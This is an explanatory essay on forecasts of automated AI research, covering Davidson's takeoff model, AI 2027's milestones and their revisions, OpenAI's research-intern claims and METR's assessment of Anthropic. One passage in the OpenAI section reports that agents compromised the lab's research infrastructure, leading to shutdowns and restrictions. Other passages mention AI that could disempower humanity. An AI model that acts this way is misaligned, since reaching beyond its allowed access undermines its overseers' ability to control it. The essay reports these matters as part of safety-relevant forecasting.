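# Automated AI research as the key milestone in AI forecasts

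## Why forecast the automation of AI research: the feedback loop and Davidson's 2023 model

Automating AI R&D means having AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Automation is full when this work no longer needs human researchers. Some forecasters focus on predicting this milestone more than human-level AI in general or changes in the economy, because it could create a feedback loop in which AI that improves AI makes all later developments arrive sooner. In 2023, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the best-known early attempt to quantify this loop.

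Most forecasts of advanced AI have been about milestones other than the automation of AI research. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which refers to a level of ability, though definitions vary. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can "readily" perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from handing the task to AI and could finish the necessary engineering and reorganisation within a year. Another milestone is transformative AI, which is defined by the size of its effect. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy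 Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) that most people who came across this definition misunderstood it.

Economic growth is at least a published statistic. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* includes a measure based on it, the time it takes world GDP growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. The recent rate is about 3%. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, had also defined transformative AI in terms of growth, as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if everyone used it wherever it was profitable.

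Someone with one view of the technology could still give dates for these events that are years apart. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson guessed that AI able to automate all of the economy's cognitive tasks would arrive about three years after AI able to automate 20% of them. He thought actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, assuming the AI did what its makers intended. Computers and the internet took decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms facing replacement would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over decisions even to systems with a good record.

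### The argument for watching AI research

Davidson gives several reasons to expect early automation of AI research: it is cognitive work, people do nearly all of it on computers, and frontier researchers work for the firms with the best models. Code is also plentiful as training data, the work rarely involves handling physical objects, and AI was already helping with it in 2023. Researchers know their own tasks better than anyone else's. They can use a new tool in their own work without regulatory approval or a marketing campaign, and faster research becomes more valuable as AGI gets closer.

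This argument is good for the engineering part of AI R&D but weaker for the rest. Davidson's list of what makes a task easy for AI includes quick feedback, many human demonstrations, and answers that are easier to check than to produce. Writing code fits that list well, but choosing a research direction does not, partly because a direction may take months to succeed or fail.

If AI does take over much of this work, research speeds up, better systems arrive sooner, and those systems take over more of the research. Davidson says he used to give weight to economists' worry that AI might automate 90% of tasks and then stall on the last 10%. He came to think that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would accelerate AI research and attract so much investment that the remaining 10% would soon be automated too.

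GDP would reflect all this only after a delay. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that faster growth is a delayed effect of new AI capabilities, so extrapolating GDP to predict AI is like extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that it could come years before growth picks up. He gives a historical precedent but warns against relying on it. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output stayed on its old trend and only accelerated noticeably around 1850. Kokotajlo later led the AI 2027 scenario, whose milestones are based on the automation of AI research.

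Incentives could lengthen the lag further, because a company whose model can do AI research may prefer to keep it on that work rather than spend effort selling it to insurers and hospitals. Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some AI system could disempower humanity.

Capability metrics give an earlier signal than economic metrics, which Davidson calls "lagging indicators" of AI capabilities. But he also grants that capability metrics are much harder to measure and track, and that they may turn out to be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". Statistical agencies publish GDP, but nobody publishes the share of AI research that AI can do.

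### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to PASTA

The idea of this feedback loop is much older than the models of it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good set a very high bar for starting the loop, since the machine must be better than everyone at every intellectual activity. But he did not think a machine of ordinary human intellect would be far from that bar. If engineers could build one, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

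In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky forecasts a less demanding milestone, which he calls PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is one AI system, or a collection of them, that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He chose it partly to avoid the baggage of the AGI debate, since he thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history. In his version of the feedback loop, ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas, including some for making AI systems better and cheaper. Computers have not closed this loop so far because people still do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA could close it by being as good as people at making more PASTA, even if it did not surpass human scientists or rewrite its own code.

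PASTA is broader than the automation of AI R&D because it also covers the rest of science and technology. An AI system that could run an AI lab's research might be useless in a chemistry lab. Forecasters who focus on the narrower milestone expect that such a system would soon help build one that is useful there too.

### How Davidson's model works

Good and Karnofsky describe what happens once machines can do all of the relevant work, while in Davidson's model the loop starts earlier, when AI can do some of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places his model in a line of forecasts that began with Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil comparing computers with the brain and later included Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing power needed to train a human-level system. Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research.

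The central quantity is effective compute, which Davidson calculates for the largest training run in the world at a given time:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. "Software" means the quality of the training algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles effective compute. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The model represents all progress in ideas as a saving in compute. This relies on the strong assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median estimate of that amount was 10³⁶ FLOP, when the largest training run to date had used about 3 × 10²⁴.

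Davidson then estimates the "effective FLOP gap", the increase in effective compute needed to go from training AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to training AI that can perform all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, and he finds anything from about 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. The evidence is thin and mixed. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it roughly five orders of magnitude. The loose correlation between brain size and IQ suggests about two orders of magnitude. The gap could exceed five orders of magnitude if the hardest tasks require training on problems that take months to play out, but it would be smaller if firms find it nearly as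 hard to automate part of a job as the whole of it.

To estimate how long crossing the gap would take, Davidson starts with a toy model in which human investment drives all progress and AI contributes nothing to research. Once investors recognize AI's potential, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, the share of those chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, and software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, for an average near 0.5. At that rate, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years.

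The Full Takeoff Model adds the feedback. As effective compute grows, AI performs a larger share of the tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. Say it takes over half of the tasks in some field of research. The human researchers move to the other half and get twice as much done on each task, AI at least keeps pace on its own half, and total output doubles. Copies of AI are cheap, so output on the automated half can rise much further, but the human half then holds everything back. For a share *x* of tasks automated, the model puts the short-run boost between

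1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³

where the exponent 3 reflects Davidson's best guess at how badly the remaining tasks slow down the whole. Automating 20% of tasks gives a boost of about 1.25 to 2, half gives 2 to 8, and three quarters gives 4 to 64. Equipment sets a further limit, and in software research the equipment is the computing power for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. Even inside the model, then, GDP is the duller instrument.

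### What the numbers support

With human investment alone, the full model takes about 12 years to get from 20% to 100%. This is longer than the toy model's eight years because the full model includes delays and bottlenecks that the toy model leaves out. Adding AI automation cuts the time to about five years. This drop is the best single measure of the feedback's effect in Davidson's report, although not all of it comes from automating research. AI also makes the simulated economy richer, which increases spending on chips.

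Those figures use a single best guess for each input. The research organisation Epoch AI coded the model and ran it on 10,000 random samples of the inputs, as described in its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The median time fell to about three years, partly because the sampling favours smaller gaps and partly because some samples make AI research much easier to automate than other work. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye to account for what the model omits.

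| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, simulation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Software and hardware R&D, simulation | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Whole economy, Davidson's own view | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Software and hardware R&D, Davidson's own view | 1 | 5 | 25 |

All of these figures are conditional on full automation happening by 2100, and they concern what AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Davidson's text gives the simulation's 90th percentile as about 11 years, while his table gives 12.5, a small difference given the spread.

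The report's headline result, three years, is about cognitive tasks across the whole economy, so it is not quite a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, though people sometimes cite it as one. AI R&D drives progress in the model and has its own set of results, but those are durations, and the dates in the summary tables are for the whole economy. The durations for R&D are longer, but they also start earlier, so they don't mean that AI research is automated later. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already do most of the tasks in AI research. The model assumes that AI research is easier to automate than other work, and the simulation doesn't test this assumption.

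The report does support the claim that if AI can do a good part of AI research before it can do everything else, the remaining progress takes much less time, and the dates of later milestones depend on when that help begins. In one of the model's odder results, a wider gap between partly capable AI and AGI brings AGI *sooner* for a given difficulty of AGI, because useful research assistants then arrive earlier. Davidson found that shortening the time to cross this gap by two years delayed full automation by three years.

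Davidson acknowledges serious limits to his model. It treats algorithms and computing power as the inputs to AI and leaves out data, which could slow progress if good training data takes a long time to gather. It also assumes that capabilities improve smoothly, that systems are deployed as soon as they are developed, and that people move to new work as soon as AI takes over their old tasks. To correct for these limits, he adds about 30% more time in general for the frictions, but also raises the probability of a crossing of under a year by about ten percentage points, mostly in case progress jumps. He expects the deployment lag to be short within AI R&D itself, where there are no customers to persuade. This is another reason to watch research rather than GDP, although his expectation is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

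The simulation's median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors figure. This estimate is now outdated because it relied on a 2020 distribution of training requirements and on Davidson's estimate that AI could, at the time, readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. It was also sensitive to the assumed training requirement. A rerun with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ moved the date to 2033. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, forecasts the automation of AI research directly. Its date is eleven years earlier than the simulation's 2043, but the difference reflects both a different target and three years of new information.

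### AGI redefined as automated AI research

In a September 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic, Davidson defined "AGI" as AI that could do all the cognitive work of researchers at companies like Anthropic, regardless of what else it could do. He argued that such a system would immediately provide abundant research labour, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. In his example, the chips used for training could run 40 million forward passes a second, where a forward pass is one step of the model's computation. Even if a second of expert thought took a thousand passes, the chips could match 40,000 researchers who never sleep, compared with the hundreds then advancing the best models at the labs.

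He thought this might make software progress ten times as fast. Training algorithms had been improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so ten years' progress in one would mean a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. He compared this gain to going from GPT-2 to nearly GPT-4 in a year, but starting from a system that can already do the work of the best people at the leading labs.

Whether such a burst would continue depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, which Davidson illustrated with an example. One AGI writes three papers in three months, and the findings double the number of copies that the same chips can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, two AGIs write them in two months, so progress speeds up even though the doubling took more papers. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. The pace stays constant if each doubling of efficiency takes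 twice as much effort as the last. Epoch AI's data on image-recognition algorithms fell very slightly on the accelerating side of this threshold, but the data were noisy and image recognition is very different from AGI. Davidson considered the need for large computing experiments the strongest objection to his scenario, but not a decisive one.

In the talk, Davidson also listed signs of the milestone to look for, which the 2023 model lacked. Outsiders can roughly follow how many chips a lab buys, but they cannot see its algorithms improve, so he asked the labs to measure that progress themselves. They could track the efficiency of their training methods from year to year, test new models on hard research tasks, and run surveys and randomised trials of how much AI helps their staff. He proposed two warning signs: three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, in under 18 months,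 or a model that can complete a wide range of difficult AI research tasks on its own. He argued that a lab that saw either should pause unless it already had protections such as outside oversight and security good enough to keep a foreign state from stealing the model.

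## The milestones of AI 2027 and how the forecasts have moved

Davidson's talk treated automated AI research as a single event. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, splits it into steps and dates each one. In the story, a fictional lab called OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027 and has a superintelligence by December. Two supplements contain the forecasts behind the story. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI will take over the coding, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long the remaining steps will take.

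### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The sequence begins with the superhuman coder (SC). A lab has reached SC when 5% of its computing power could run 30 AI agents for each of its human research engineers, with each agent finishing the coding tasks of AI research on average 30 times as fast as the lab's best engineer. The lab would then have the equivalent of 900 (30 × 30) copies of its best engineer for every engineer it employs. The coding tasks include implementing an experiment but not thinking of it or deciding whether to run it.

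The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for the whole job, including research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. In a discussion of *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law*, one of the forecasters said the job covers everything researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above the lab's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead over the best professionals in every kind of cognitive work.

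Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a "progress multiplier" to each milestone. A multiplier of 5 means that a lab using AI makes as much software progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI, assuming little growth in computing power in either case.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone with humans only | Median date if SC comes in March 2027 | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
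| SC | 5 | 4 years | – | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The human-only times assume a fixed staff with fixed hardware. Nineteen years of this work takes only about four months because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 over that period. The median path from SC to ASI takes about a year, but the 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

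Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the multipliers and explained their reasoning. With SC, coding might go 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. They listed ways faster coding could relieve those bottlenecks, such as catching bugs before they waste a run or giving all the chips to the most urgent project. They multiplied the estimated gains to get 5.8, then lowered it to 5.

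The same method gave 417 for SAR, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high, so they used surveys instead. If every researcher worked 30 times as fast, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. They estimated that this would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7. They multiplied that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then lowered the total to 26 because copies share blind spots. The surveys were tiny. The estimate for the effect of losing computing power came from six AI safety researchers, and the estimate for the value of having only top researchers came from eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland also concede that the implausible 417 is a reason to suspect the 5 is too high.

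AI 2027 expects a superhuman coder (SC) before a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) because coding looks easier to automate than choosing experiments, since data is plentiful and results are easy to check. It still gives a 15% chance that the first SC will already be an SAR, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines.

### Two methods for dating the superhuman coder

One of Lifland and Jurkovic's methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months.

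Jurkovic and Lifland also had to choose the time horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder (SC). Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time, and Lifland chose ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland's figure applies to METR's test tasks, which are tidier than real work, and would be equivalent to about six months on a lab's actual projects.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, that is six years, which would put SC in 2031. Two assumptions bring the date forward. Lifland gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An endless series of such doublings takes 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the curve passes every possible threshold by the end of 2028, whether it is six weeks or 1,200 years. He also assumed that AI would speed up research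 before SC. With his median inputs, the model gives January 2027 under both assumptions and September 2028 with only the speed-up.

The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which people had up to eight hours. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best humans on it, then add the time needed to close the gaps between that and real work at a lab. The AI must handle longer tasks and codebases of 500,000 lines, work from a vague description without tests, and become fast and cheap enough. Lifland's largest estimate was for the gap in task length, at 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace. He trusted this method more because it estimates the gaps explicitly, while the other accounts for them only through one very long time horizon.

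| Median date for SC (80% interval), April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

FutureSearch is a forecasting company that contributed to the supplement. The last row allows for factors the models leave out, such as wars and recessions, and for mistakes in the models.

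Kokotajlo's considered median for the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, although many people believe that the median was 2027. AI 2027 set its story in that year, which was one of the most likely single years in every model. The most likely year is earlier than the median because SC could be delayed by decades but cannot arrive in the past. In Lifland's time-horizon model, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027.

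### Criticism and corrections

Dan Schwarz explained FutureSearch's later date in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 – Not So Fast*. FutureSearch accepted the benchmarks-and-gaps method and, roughly, the date for matching humans on RE-Bench, but thought several of the gaps were much wider. It disagreed most about work without outside feedback, allowing 18 months for that gap while the other forecasters allowed four and a half. Schwarz argued that if people need six months to produce or check an example of a long project, developers will struggle to train AI on such projects any faster. FutureSearch also expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the others had assumed fiftyfold.

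Later evidence at least partly supports FutureSearch's view on feedback. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a ratio of four. Being able to check the work therefore matters a great deal, though this result doesn't show how many months it will take to close the remaining gap.

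A more hostile critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), attacked the case for superexponential growth and the way the forecasters had fitted their curves. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that praises the critique's detail but not its philosophical conclusions, repeats two of its complaints. These are that the simulated dates for mastering RE-Bench differed a lot from those the fitted curve implied, and that the growth curve the forecasters showed the public was not the one in their simulation. Lifland and Jurkovic's own text supports the RE-Bench complaint. Their fitted curve reaches the target score in 2026, but the simulation draws its dates from ranges they chose by judgement, and Lifland's range extends to 2031.

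In May 2025 Lifland revised both models in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest correction was for diminishing returns, because the original models had not properly allowed for software getting harder to improve. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the benchmarks-and-gaps method. titotal thought most of the objections still stood.

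The forecasters later also admitted a coding error. The simulation estimated how much AI would speed up research at each point between the present and SC. With a speedup of 1.1 times today and 8.5 times at SC, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code returned 3.06. This overstated how much AI would help researchers before SC and made the median forecast about nine months too early.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms and denies that together they show the model is bad. But it acknowledges "a few outright errors" and estimates that the combined fixes move the model's median by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029. That is a large correction for a model whose median had been a little over two years away. It affected Lifland's considered forecast less, because he had already moved his date to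 2030 in case the model contained mistakes like these.

### The forecasts move later, then earlier

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model and changed the milestones. The Automated Coder (AC) replaced SC as the main coding milestone. A lab has AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AC is easier to reach than SC because it does not require 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. SAR also became easier to reach, because it now had to match a lab whose researchers were all as good as its best one but no faster or more numerous. The project also added Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

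The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old time-horizon model. With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before SC, partly because of diminishing returns and the coding error. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added about another. Revised estimates of other inputs accounted for the rest. The forecasters acknowledge that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

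They also expected a slower takeoff. With AI 2027's median inputs, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, though successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
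| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again, and this time new evidence was the main reason. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding agents. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one.

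*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also compared the scenario itself with events. It found that the quantities that could be measured were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the AI Futures Project had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027. But the speed-up of research by AI, the measure most closely related to the milestones, lagged well behind most of the others, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it stood when the scenario began.

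### Extrapolating uplift

By August 2026 the forecasters wanted a better measure than time horizons. Nobody knew what time horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite one did, and Kokotajlo had worried that long enough tasks would soon be too expensive for METR to build. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers.

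An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the part that AI contributes is uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts AC in May 2028.

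| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| AC at 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.2x now | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 4x now | 13 | September 2027 |

The threshold for AC matters less here than it did in the time-horizon forecast. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the full model's figure, delays the forecast by only four months. The doubling time matters far more, and the evidence for it is thin. That evidence comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. But the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. Taken at face value, the two surveys imply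 a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months out of respect for more cautious colleagues.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised a more basic problem. Engineers might work 20 times as fast with AI even if AI got nothing done without them, in which case no lab would fire its engineers. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI does a growing share of coding tasks alone and that AC arrives when it can do the full range. It then calculates the uplift at that point. It is still unclear whether real uplift indicates how close AI is to working alone.

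The forecasters also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, which gave similar dates for AC to those from uplift and time horizons. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The individual forecasts were still very wide, with 80% intervals from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. The dates in updates from August on all assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier updates were unclear about this, so the dates in the revisions table are not strictly comparable.

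### November 2026

The largest revision came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of SAR arriving before 2029. The update also gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The main reason for the revision was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

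The forecasters acknowledge that their model did not predict this acceleration. Even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. They tried replacing the model with simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gives SAR in July or September 2027, and extrapolating the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. They also tried keeping only the old model's simulations that matched the new acceleration, which gave February 2027. That date deserves the least weight because it comes from a small share of the simulations of a model that had just failed a test, and the forecasters had no firm explanation for the failure. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem but rely on a short stretch of recent data.

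Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also argued that forecasters should have updated months earlier, based on what the labs were already saying.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the forecasts give time horizons far longer than AI achieves on real work inside the labs. At 80% reliability, the AI 2027 scenario implies horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal tasks. Extrapolations of METR's measure were 33 and 41 times too long. Lifland had allowed for some of this gap in 2025 by requiring a horizon on METR's tasks 20 times longer than the one he thought real work would demand, but a ratio above 110 is much larger. Naam's comparison weakens the original scenario more than it weakens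 the November forecasts, which rely mostly on how fast research is already going.

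## OpenAI's research intern and what has been measured inside the labs

The AI Futures Project forecasts from outside the labs, but OpenAI has set its own target dates. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said "AGI" had come to mean too many things. He thought it was more useful to name a particular system and a date than to look for a definition that would satisfy everyone.

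The new goals were only a little better defined. Pachocki described the automated researcher as a system that could carry out larger research projects on its own. OpenAI named the intern after a job and set a deadline for it, but gave no test for whether a system qualified.

### What OpenAI reported in September 2026

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself chose the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements. OpenAI did not publish a pass mark, such as a success rate on tasks lasting several days, so outsiders have nothing to check the claim against.

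Many of OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend eight hours on a job that a person would finish in one, or on a job that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

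Researchers also contributed code faster, and in August each person running experiments ran more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also had much more computing power by then, which would allow more experiments even without better agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI likewise expects research progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

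The best evidence about the intern itself is how often agents succeed at what researchers ask them to do. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge this on tasks with a known outcome, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. This is consistent with the definition, since an intern works under direction. The definition also includes tasks that take several days. OpenAI's evidence is weakest for these, because they are longer than the tasks described above and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

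OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. That small share doesn't prove that agents contribute little to planning, because an important decision can take few words. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The system it hopes to have by March 2028 would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet that goal without reaching AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which must beat the best people at choosing what to try.

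OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities. In July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results) on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted its Astra models to more secure environments. The computing power used by those models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a lab's overall research.

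### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving, which METR tried to measure at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

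*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

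METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
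| METR's overall judgement | about 2x |

The overall judgement covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. It suggests two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

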